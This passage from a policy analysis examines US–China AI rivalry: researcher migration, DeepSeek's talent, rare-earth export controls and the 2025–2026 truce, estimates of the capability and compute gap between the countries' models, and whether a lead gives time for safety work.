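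Few of the best Chinese researchers have left the United States. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers from China who worked at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang checked in late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates stayed long term, so six years of hostility had barely changed the pattern in this group.

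But the 10 who went to China were influential. Yang and one other founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Nobody knows how many would have gone anyway. The study covers people already established in 2019, and a student just starting out then may have had less reason to stay.

Flynn and colleagues' estimates allow a rough comparison of the losses from fewer arrivals and from more departures. Suppose that without the tensions 1,000 Chinese students would have started American doctorates and 90% would have stayed, leaving 900 researchers. If 15% fewer students come and each is 4% less likely to stay, 850 arrive and about 734 remain. The United States would lose 166 researchers, 135 of them because of the fall in arrivals. A government that wanted more Chinese talent would therefore gain most by attracting more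 students.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. This is the most alarming recent number, but it is harder to use because the accompanying chart shows net flows, which are arrivals minus departures. In the full chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American net gain, as a 12-month average, falls from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

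The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent outside China, so they are poor evidence about Chinese researchers. Stanford HAI itself describes the American figures as nearly a mirror image of India's. A net figure can also exaggerate a change. If arrivals fell from 500 to 400 while departures stayed at 350, the net gain would drop by two thirds, even though arrivals fell by only a fifth. In the actual data, Stanford HAI found that departures were also falling and that people were increasingly staying where they were.

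The timing also makes it harder to blame the measures of 2018 to 2020. If the 89% refers to the net figure, the American gain was about 240 in 2017 and rose by more than a third by 2022, after the China Initiative and Proclamation 10043. The collapse came later, and the visa threats and H-1B fee of 2025 could have contributed to the last part of it, although most of that year had passed before the fee took effect.

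### Talent that never left China

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a Chinese lab that relies on people educated in China. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five major papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
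|---|---:|---:|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

The number of researchers with American experience is probably too high. Their career histories come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, which can merge the records of people who share a name. The first study's list of American employers includes a children's hospital and a cancer centre. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund in Hangzhou. Mistaken mergers add foreign jobs to people's records, so the true share who never left China may be well above half. OpenAlex can also split one person's record in two, which would hide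 real experience abroad, but the odd employers suggest that merging is the bigger problem.

Even among the 49 DeepSeek authors with a recorded American affiliation, 31 had one for only a year. Zegart and Johnston see the group as evidence that American institutions train people who then leave. The 49 were the most cited of DeepSeek's authors, so their time abroad may have mattered more than one would expect from their number. But a study of a Chinese company's staff will mostly find people who ended up in China, so it can't show what proportion of Chinese students leave the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang measured this the right way, by starting with people in America and following them, and found that most had stayed.

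The DeepSeek studies do show that a lab can get close to the frontier with mostly home-grown staff. American visa policy can explain only a little of this. It may have led some students to stay in China, but China had to build the universities and companies that made staying worthwhile. The 2025 measures can't have influenced V3, because DeepSeek had already released it.

### What China offers, and whom it holds back

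China was recruiting scientists long before the China Initiative. Its Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2008, offered researchers abroad money and laboratories if they came to work in China, and undeclared payments from such programmes prompted some of the American investigations. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China had few places where a researcher could work at the frontier of AI. Now it has several, and they are well funded. Moonshot alone had raised more than a billion dollars by late 2025. A Chinese graduate can do similar work without moving abroad or using a second language.

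In October 2025 Beijing introduced the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers, who can apply without a job offer. Beijing had approved the visa in August, before Trump announced the H-1B fee in September, so it wasn't a response to the fee. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to go home, which limits its effect on the flow of Chinese researchers. It may help attract Chinese-born American citizens, as well as Indians and others whom the fee puts off.

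The Chinese government also makes it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that US officials might detain them. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports.

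These limits keep some people in China regardless of US visa decisions, so US restrictions explain only part of the fall in arrivals. The limits also suggest that Beijing fears losing its AI researchers, so American restrictions probably aren't sending it all the talent it wants. Both governments now treat researchers as a possible source of leaks. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Britta Glennon, one of the economists behind the study of US–China tensions, said that each was trying to be "self-sufficient in science and less international".

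### Whether people fit the objection better than chips

The objection to chip controls holds only if they prompt China to make an effort it wouldn't otherwise have made, and that effort succeeds. A restriction on researchers can narrow the American lead without any response from Beijing, because the United States loses a researcher's work immediately and China gains it if the researcher goes there.

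Suppose an American-trained researcher adds one unit of research strength to whichever country they settle in, and the same person trained in China adds 0.8 units there. If the United States admits 100 Chinese students and 90 stay, it gains 90 units and China gains 10, so the American lead grows by 80. If it turns all 100 away and they work in China, China gains 80 units and the American lead shrinks by 80, leaving it 160 units smaller than if the students had been admitted.

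The result depends mainly on how many students would have stayed in the United States. If the share who stay is s, and a researcher trained in China is worth v times as much as one trained in America, refusing students increases the American lead only if v is less than 1 − 2s. That can't happen if at least half of them stay. If only 30% stayed, refusal would help only if Chinese training were less than 40% as good as American training, which is hard to believe of a country that produced DeepSeek. Some of the people the United States rejects would go to Britain or Singapore instead, so China would gain less. If half did, the lead in the first example would shrink by 120 units instead of 160.

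The strongest objection to this calculation is espionage. If one of the 100 students later stole something, the theft would have to be worth as much to China as 160 researchers to justify turning everyone away. Most university research is worth far less than that. The trained parameters and methods of a frontier model might be worth that much, particularly if AI can soon do research by itself. The risk of espionage is a good reason for a lab to vet the few people who can reach its most valuable secrets, and for the government to exclude applicants with real ties to Chinese weapons research, but it is a weak reason to discourage Chinese students in general.

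Broad restrictions on Chinese researchers fit the objection better than chip controls do, because they first deprive the United States of talent, whereas chip controls first deprive China of chips. But the restrictions have probably contributed only a little to China's progress in AI so far, since few leading researchers have left the United States and China's growing supply of talent comes mostly from its own universities.

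These restrictions are also an imperfect test of lead-seeking, because Washington designed the China Initiative to catch thieves and the H-1B fee to protect American jobs. Many supporters of a long American lead oppose both and still want strict limits on chips. Sheehan and Zhuang count America's advantage in chips and its pool of researchers as two strengths it should keep.

How long students take to become useful also matters. Someone who couldn't start a doctorate in 2025 would normally have finished it in about 2030 or 2031, after the period that Anthropic considers critical, though doctoral students often do important research before they graduate. Over the next two or three years, the lead depends more on the Chinese researchers who already work in American labs than on new students. Measures that affect these researchers directly could do damage much faster. The order of June 2026,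 which cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models, might have done so if it had lasted.

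## China's rare-earth controls and the bargaining that followed

China can also retaliate against American controls by withholding minerals that American industry has trouble getting elsewhere. In 2025 it withheld enough to stop car production lines, and Washington made some of its own technology controls negotiable to restore the supply.

### Small quantities, few suppliers

Rare earths are 17 metals whose most valuable use is in very strong permanent magnets. *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists electric cars, AI data centres and weapons among the products that depend on these magnets. Gallium and germanium aren't rare earths, but they raise the same problem. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared sensors and fibre-optic cable. AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so a shortage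 of either metal would hurt weapons makers sooner than Nvidia.

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate because they are so similar chemically. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91%, and made 94% of the magnets, up from about half in 2005.

China's leverage comes from being able to cut off rare-earth supplies altogether. Buyers could easily afford higher prices, since the IEA calculates that a car would cost only 0.1% more if rare earths tripled in price.

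### From licences to a truce

China had tried rare-earth controls before, against Japan in 2010. According to Just Security, the legal framework for the later controls dates to 2020, when China, facing more American controls, passed an export control law that mirrored features of the American system.

China began using that law on minerals for chips in July 2023, when it announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published limits on chipmaking machines. It announced licence requirements for graphite in October, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. On 3 December 2024, a day after the US restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned most sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Officials can't write rules like these in a day or two, so Beijing probably had them ready and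 waited for an occasion. The American controls therefore explain when Beijing acted better than they explain why it prepared the rules.

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most of the world. Two days later China imposed its most damaging restrictions, requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which improve the performance of magnets. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* treats this as a response to the tariffs, which weren't an attempt to preserve a lead in AI. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers in the US and Europe cut production or briefly shut down.

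A tariff truce in May didn't end the shortage, because Beijing was slow to issue licences. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software and jet engine parts, and began revoking Chinese students' visas. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that none of these measures seemed meant to last. In June each government agreed to ease some of its restrictions in return for the other doing the same. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China delivered the rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures".

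The next exchange was more directly about technology. Companies on the Entity List could get around its restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on the equipment and know-how for processing them. It also required licences for foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese methods, so a German company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to a customer in Texas. The US had used a similar rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips.

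Nine days is too short to draft controls that broad. IFP thought Beijing's likely motives included gaining leverage in trade talks, retaliating against American restrictions and perhaps entrenching its dominance of the industry. Beijing may have chosen the date in response to the Affiliates Rule, but Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the end of the month, so Beijing had a reason to want something to trade whatever Washington did.

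They met in South Korea on 30 October. According to the White House's account in Fortune (2025), China agreed to pause its new controls and the US agreed to roll back its expanded curbs on Chinese companies. Both suspensions ran for a year from November. China also suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales, but kept it for American military users. April's licensing rules stayed in force, as Free Malaysia Today's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (2025) pointed out, so manufacturers still needed Beijing's approval for dysprosium and terbium.

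### What happened when the year ran out

In November 2026 both governments extended the truce by only two months. China's October 2025 rules are on hold until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Affiliates Rule is on hold until the same day, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The matching dates suggest negotiators arranged the extensions together, probably during talks in September.

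Washington then tested the arrangement on 16 November by releasing the rule that stops Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk of diversion. The next day China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

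But a week later the same ministry extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing had just been provoked and could have let the ban resume automatically, but it chose not to. It may be waiting, since each two-month extension gives it another chance to reconsider.

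### What Washington gave up

The US had imposed some of the controls it traded away only to have something to trade. Its limits on chip-design software lasted a few weeks, and lifting them returned the US to its position in the spring.

It is harder to establish whether Nvidia's H20 chip was part of the bargain. When sales resumed in July 2025, Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to Malay Mail (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip", although he had denied to Congress in June that there was a quid pro quo. Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump days before the reversal, so lobbying may have mattered as much as magnets. The later decision on the H200 came after China had agreed to the truce, so it is harder to explain as a concession made to obtain minerals.

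The clearest concession is the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. While the rule is suspended, a listed chipmaker's subsidiary can still buy less advanced tools and parts that its parent can't. The suspension didn't make advanced AI chips available, because the controls on those chips cover buyers throughout China, whether or not they are on a list.

Washington also held off on new measures. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had told the export-control bureau to avoid tough moves on China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). By February 2026 the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres, according to StratNews Global's *US Pauses China Tech Curbs Ahead Of Trump–Xi Meet*. Neither measure would have done much to slow Chinese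 AI. Other measures may never have been drafted, so the known concessions probably understate the effect. But Trump also wanted a summit and a wider trade deal, and might have held back even without a threat to mineral supplies.

The main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place through the bargaining, apart from the exceptions for Nvidia's H20 and H200. China's mineral restrictions seem to have led to delays and softer enforcement of less central controls. They didn't prevent the November 2026 rule, which probably matters more to Chinese AI labs than the Affiliates Rule does.

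### Whether chip controls should be for sale

McGuire, a former US official, objected to the 2025 truce. He saw the rare-earth rules as an attempt to deter the US from imposing any more controls. "Instead of punching back, we agreed to roll back our controls," he said in a Bloomberg story carried by SupplyChainBrain.

The order of events gives him some support. Washington made concessions in June and July 2025, and in October it faced a much bigger threat, as the deterrence model would predict. But Washington had also issued the Affiliates Rule in between, so the spiral model fits too. And some analysts quoted in *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls* thought the administration may have had little choice. Refusing to bargain would have meant accepting shortages that U.S. manufacturers had no quick way to fix.

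Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects for a nearly opposite reason. It argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint, because of smuggling and more efficient models. It proposes that the US and its partners instead combine several kinds of control, including checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud.

A good bargaining chip is easy to give up and valuable to the other side. If the chip controls work as well as McGuire thinks, the US would lose a lot by lifting them. Beijing, however, has little reason to make concessions for their removal if they work as badly as Chatham House thinks. Its rationing of the H200 suggests that it won't concede much for finished chips, at least while it is protecting Huawei. It might concede more for chipmaking machines, but even some critics of the chip bans want to keep the controls on those.

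### When China's own restrictions backfired

If denying a rival something it needs usually makes the rival stronger, China's restrictions should strengthen the countries it cuts off. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the rare-earth cuts of 2010. That July, China reduced its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September it reportedly halted shipments to Japan after a Chinese trawler and Japanese coast guard boats collided. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

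The researchers measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was to five rare earths. For each element, they multiplied the amount an industry needed, including what its suppliers used, by a score for how hard the element was to replace, then added the results. An industry that relied on dysprosium, which has few good substitutes, therefore counted as more exposed than one that used the same amount of an element that was easier to replace. The researchers then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

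Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% over the nine years from 2010 to 2018. One South Korean company patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet, citing the recent price rise. Exposed industries inside China, where rare earths stayed plentiful, showed no significant gain in patents or exports.

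The price shock is a better explanation for the surge in patents than growing interest in electric cars and wind turbines, which could have produced some of the same patents. Alfaro and colleagues allowed for each industry's overall patenting, and the surge faded after China lifted its restrictions. The effect on exports was strongest in Japan and Europe. For the United States alone, it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

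These comparisons are between industries, so they don't show that the rest of the world gained overall. In the researchers' economic model, innovation offset nearly all of the other countries' losses, while China gained modestly overall from the higher prices. The restrictions backfired in the sense that the foreign industries they should have hurt most grew faster than others. Chinese importers had responded to the American rule of 2007 in a similar way.

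The companies mostly found ways to use less of the rare earths, as DeepSeek did with chips. But a carmaker that designs a motor without dysprosium no longer needs the metal, whereas DeepSeek used what it saved to build a bigger model and still wanted more chips.

### How fast other countries are replacing China

New supply came much more slowly than new patents. The owner of Mountain Pass, the main American mine, went bankrupt, and the mine didn't reopen until 2018. Fourteen years after the cuts, China still refined about 90% of the world's magnet rare earths.

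That share has begun to fall. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) puts the largest refiner's share at over 90% in 2023 and 85% in 2025. The drop came from new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. Refineries take years to build, so China's 2025 controls can't explain much of the drop. If companies finish their planned projects on time, the share will be 70% in 2035.

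Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but they have yet to spend much of it. The IEA estimates that building enough mines, refineries and magnet factories for the world outside China would cost about $60 billion over ten years, less than half of what China has spent on its chip industry since 2014. Equipment is another obstacle. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a key step in making high-performance magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. Even with planned expansions, existing plants outside China would meet less than 20% of magnet demand outside China in 2035.

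China's restrictions have therefore provoked the kind of effort that critics expect from American chip controls, but they still won concessions 15 years after China first used them. American controls could likewise spur China on and still hold it back for a decade. The comparison isn't exact, because China lifted its quotas after five years and prices fell, which hurt new mines abroad. Huawei has had no such setback, since Beijing protects its market even when Washington allows Nvidia to sell chips there. Because replacement is slow, China will probably still be able to threaten the US magnet supply throughout the years that Anthropic considers critical.

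## Whether the gap between US and Chinese AI has widened or narrowed

Judging whether American policy has protected or eroded the country's lead in AI requires knowing how large that lead is, and recent estimates range from weeks to nine months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts thought it could bring China within "weeks" of the United States, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Four months later, Ahmed raised the prospect of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. Both were guesses about how the gap would change. The organisations that measure the gap also disagree, though less than it first appears.

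### The main measures

Epoch AI compared the two countries' best models on its Capabilities Index (ECI) for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. It measured the gap as how long ago the best American model had matched that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months. The longest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

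A later Epoch AI study compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. People often treat this comparison as another measure of the American lead, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI isn't neutral, since part of its job is to help NIST "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But its result agrees with the ECI, on which V4 Pro scored 149.2. GPT-5 had passed that score eight and a half months earlier.

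Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used votes from Arena, a website where people choose which of two anonymous models' answers they prefer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how open-weight models compare with closed ones on a single skill, carrying out cyberattacks. It updated its estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Measure | Period | American or closed-model lead | Main weakness |
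|---|---|---:|---|
| Epoch AI, US and Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Averages gaps of 4 to 14 months |
| Epoch AI, closed and open models | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Counts some weaker models as level |
| Stanford HAI, users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7% | Voters can't easily judge difficult answers |
| CAISI, a set of benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months | Covers one Chinese company's model |
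| AISI, cyberattacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Covers one kind of skill |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of Chinese model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0 on the ECI and was five months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is reasonable for DeepSeek, but China as a whole was closer to the US.

Arena's user votes give the smallest gap between the top American and Chinese models, at 2.7%. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quoted Stanford's conclusion that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead." But 2.7% is a percentage of a chess-style rating, which has no natural zero. If the top rating was about 1,500, the gap was about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Votes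 also stop being informative once both models answer most everyday questions well, because few voters can judge harder answers, such as which of two long proofs is correct.

Benchmarks can include very hard questions, but developers can train for the public ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly for this reason. It also notes that the leading American labs don't always release their best models, so comparing released models can understate their lead.

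Kimi K3's results varied a lot by type of test. On the ECI, it was about 5 points behind the best American model. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall in the British and American cyberattack test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST reported on the test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

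Moonshot then improved quickly. By December, AISI had found that Moonshot's October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap in cyber ability had stayed roughly the same since July, while both sides had become more capable.

### How eight points became four months

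During the first five months of 2026, the best closed models were on average 8 points ahead of the best open ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, 8 points should take about seven months, but Epoch AI reported a gap of four months.

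Most of the difference comes from how the study defined catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the closed model were 3 points ahead and the typical error in that difference were 2 points, the open model would still score higher about 7% of the time, so it would count as having caught up.

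When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the gap rose to six months, which is close to seven. The remaining difference could be because the frontier advances in jumps and because Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds results. It raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 159.4 to 161.7 between the two studies, so scores from the two aren't exactly comparable.

Four months is therefore closer to the smallest gap the data allow than to the most likely one. It also isn't evidence that the lead has shrunk from the seven-month average of earlier years, because the two studies used different rules. Epoch AI's previous comparison of open and closed models found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by that measure the gap has grown slightly.

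### The gap from one Chinese model to the next

The table measures the gap the same way throughout, using the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026. For some of the Chinese models that set a new national record, it shows how much earlier the first American model with a higher score came out. The last column compares each Chinese model with the best American model available at the time.

| Chinese model | Release | First American model to score higher | Gap in months | Gap in points |
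|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

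R1's gap is smaller than the four-month minimum in Epoch AI's comparison of the US and China. Later revisions to the scores may explain the difference, since V3.2's score also rose, from 144.6 to 146.5.

Whether the US lead over China has widened or narrowed depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. In months, the lead grew during 2025 and then shrank, from 7.5 in December 2025 to 5.2 in May 2026. Over the same five months, the gap in points grew from 6.6 to 8.2, as American models improved unusually fast, by nearly 9 points. Chinese labs were reaching American levels sooner than before, but the newest American models had moved further ahead.

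The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a month every month between Chinese releases and then drops on the day of a release. On 15 July 2026 it was 7.1 months, and the next day, when Moonshot released K3, it fell to 4.4 months.

These figures are also less precise than they look. The 90% range for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of seven months at the bottom and less than three at the top. The differences between the last few rows could easily be noise.

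The October figure, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, is just as fragile, because American scores barely moved for months after GPT-5.5 Pro's release in April. K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the ECI, and the best American model in Epoch AI's September data was still Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Under the rule that scores within a point are equal, K3.1 Pro matched the best American model as of mid-August, so the gap on 23 October was ten weeks at most. That assumes Epoch AI hadn't revised the older scores in the meantime.

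In November, Dan Wang put the US lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. This is longer than most of the gaps in the table, but the table measures the gap on the day of a Chinese release, when it is smallest.

Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* argues that counting months is the wrong approach, because two countries only months apart are effectively tied and the speed at which each is improving matters as much as its position. But speed is no easier to interpret, because which country is improving faster depends on the start date. Between R1's release and K3's, the best American score rose by 13 points a year and the best Chinese score by 12. Starting from December 2025, the Chinese score rose faster, by 17 points a year to America's 15.

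### Ten times the compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger. IFP's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published in December 2026, put the ratio at about 10 to 1 between the top labs and 8 to 1 between the two countries. Parrack had estimated 9 to 1 in October, and Wang estimated about 7 to 1.

These ratios are smaller than the gap in new production, where Huawei's chips provide about 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Chinese companies have also bought, smuggled and rented American chips, and the chips they acquired in earlier years still work.

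China is closer to the United States in data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3 to 1 in favour of the United States. The count includes ordinary data centres as well as those for AI, and other published estimates for China differ from one another by a factor of 15. But if the count is roughly right, China's shortage of advanced chips is much greater than its shortage of data centres to house them.

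Chinese labs have come close to American ones with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored 2 points lower. It estimates that xAI, another American company, used about 86 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly below K2.5. Epoch AI labels both American estimates speculative, but unless they are very wrong, Moonshot still used much less compute.

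When progress is rapid, a lab with much less compute can be only months behind. Suppose that each year American labs quadruple the compute behind their best models, and better methods make each unit of compute four times as useful, as Amodei guesses. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year. A Chinese lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind (log 10 ÷ log 16 = 0.83 years).

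The Chinese lab can also concentrate its chips on its best model. American labs use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. If a Chinese lab puts 30% of its compute into its best model and an American lab puts in only 10%, the American lab's advantage on that model falls to 3.3 to 1. The gap is then about five months, close to those in the table. By the same calculation, doubling the American advantage in compute would add only three months to the lead.

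AI progress depends on more than compute. IFP points out that China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity and has the same access to public internet data. Distillation also brings Chinese models closer to American ones.

A lab with ten times the compute has advantages that don't show up in a comparison of the best models. It can serve more customers and try more ideas at once, and as AI takes over research, extra compute could do the work of extra researchers. Parrack considers the objection that the US can't rely on this advantage because China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. At a national ratio of 8 to 1 in America's favor, a Chinese project with every chip in the country would have more compute than an American lab with a tenth of the US total.

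### What would have happened without the controls

Gregory Allen of CSIS has suggested that without export controls, the world's first cluster of a million AI chips might have been in China. In 2025, three Chinese companies had orders worth over $16 billion for more than 1.3 million H20s, according to IFP. That was more than six times the number of chips in Colossus, then the largest cluster in the world. But the H20s were weaker chips, and the three companies might not have put them all in one place or used them to train a single model.

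To pay for the first million-chip cluster, a Chinese company would have had to spend most of its budget on it or get a lot of help from Beijing. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $30 billion, before buildings and power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

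The spending figures support the more sceptical view that the gap would be much the same without the controls. The four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026, while Alibaba's plan works out at about $18 billion a year, or a ninth as much. That is close to the ratio in compute, so higher spending might explain most of the American advantage. However, companies that can't buy the chips they want have less reason to budget for them, so the controls could have caused part of the difference in spending.

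Chinese labs would probably have bought more American chips if they could. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia despite years of restrictions. Nvidia was short of chips, so extra sales to China would also have left fewer for American labs.

As a rough illustration, suppose American companies have 8 units of compute and Chinese companies have 1. If one of the American units had gone to China instead, the ratio would be 7 to 2, or 3.5 to 1. With effective compute growing 16-fold a year, that would cut the American lead by about three and a half months, so a five-month lead would shrink to about a month and a half.

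The true effect could be smaller if the chip shortage encouraged Chinese innovation, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argued it probably did. But DeepSeek's case suggests that the shortage explains only a small part of Chinese efficiency.

The effect could also be larger, because Huawei would still have had TSMC to make its chips.

The history of the gap doesn't settle the matter either. China caught up fastest between May 2024 and January 2025, more than a year after the first chip controls. But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could legally buy until the rules were tightened in October 2023, so the timing is weak evidence against the controls. The gap then widened during 2025, when the tighter rules should have begun to hurt. But OpenAI and its American rivals were also improving their new reasoning models quickly that year, and they might have pulled ahead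 anyway.

Export controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply of advanced chips. They have probably also kept its best models a few months further behind than they would otherwise be, though that depends on how well labs turn extra compute into better models. Their effect on the use of AI across the economy is the least certain. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers and companies care more about cheap, efficient models and wide adoption than about reaching the frontier first. A factory can use a model that isn't the world's best, but it still needs chips to run it.

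### Where each measure stands

The American lead in general ability is much smaller than it was in May 2024 but larger than when R1 came out. Since the end of 2025 it has mostly been between four and eight months on the ECI, depending on the date and how ties are handled, and the data are too noisy to show a trend. Measured in points, the gap reached 8 in the spring of 2026 and was shrinking by July.

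Open models have caught up somewhat in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026. Votes by ordinary users show hardly any American lead, but these votes probably wouldn't reveal a large lead on the hardest tasks.

The US has about eight times as much compute as China, and its lead may be growing, since CFR expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind Nvidia's. Chinese labs could still keep their models within a few months of the frontier, as they have so far, while falling further behind in how many people they can serve and how many experiments they can run.

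## Whether the remaining lead would give time for safety work

Since the end of 2025, the best Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months behind the best American ones. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay that argues for staying ahead of China, says, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." But the length of the lead isn't the same as the time available for safety work. If Chinese labs depend on American work, an American pause would slow them too, and the time available would be longer than the lead. It would be shorter if Chinese labs saw an opening and sped up.

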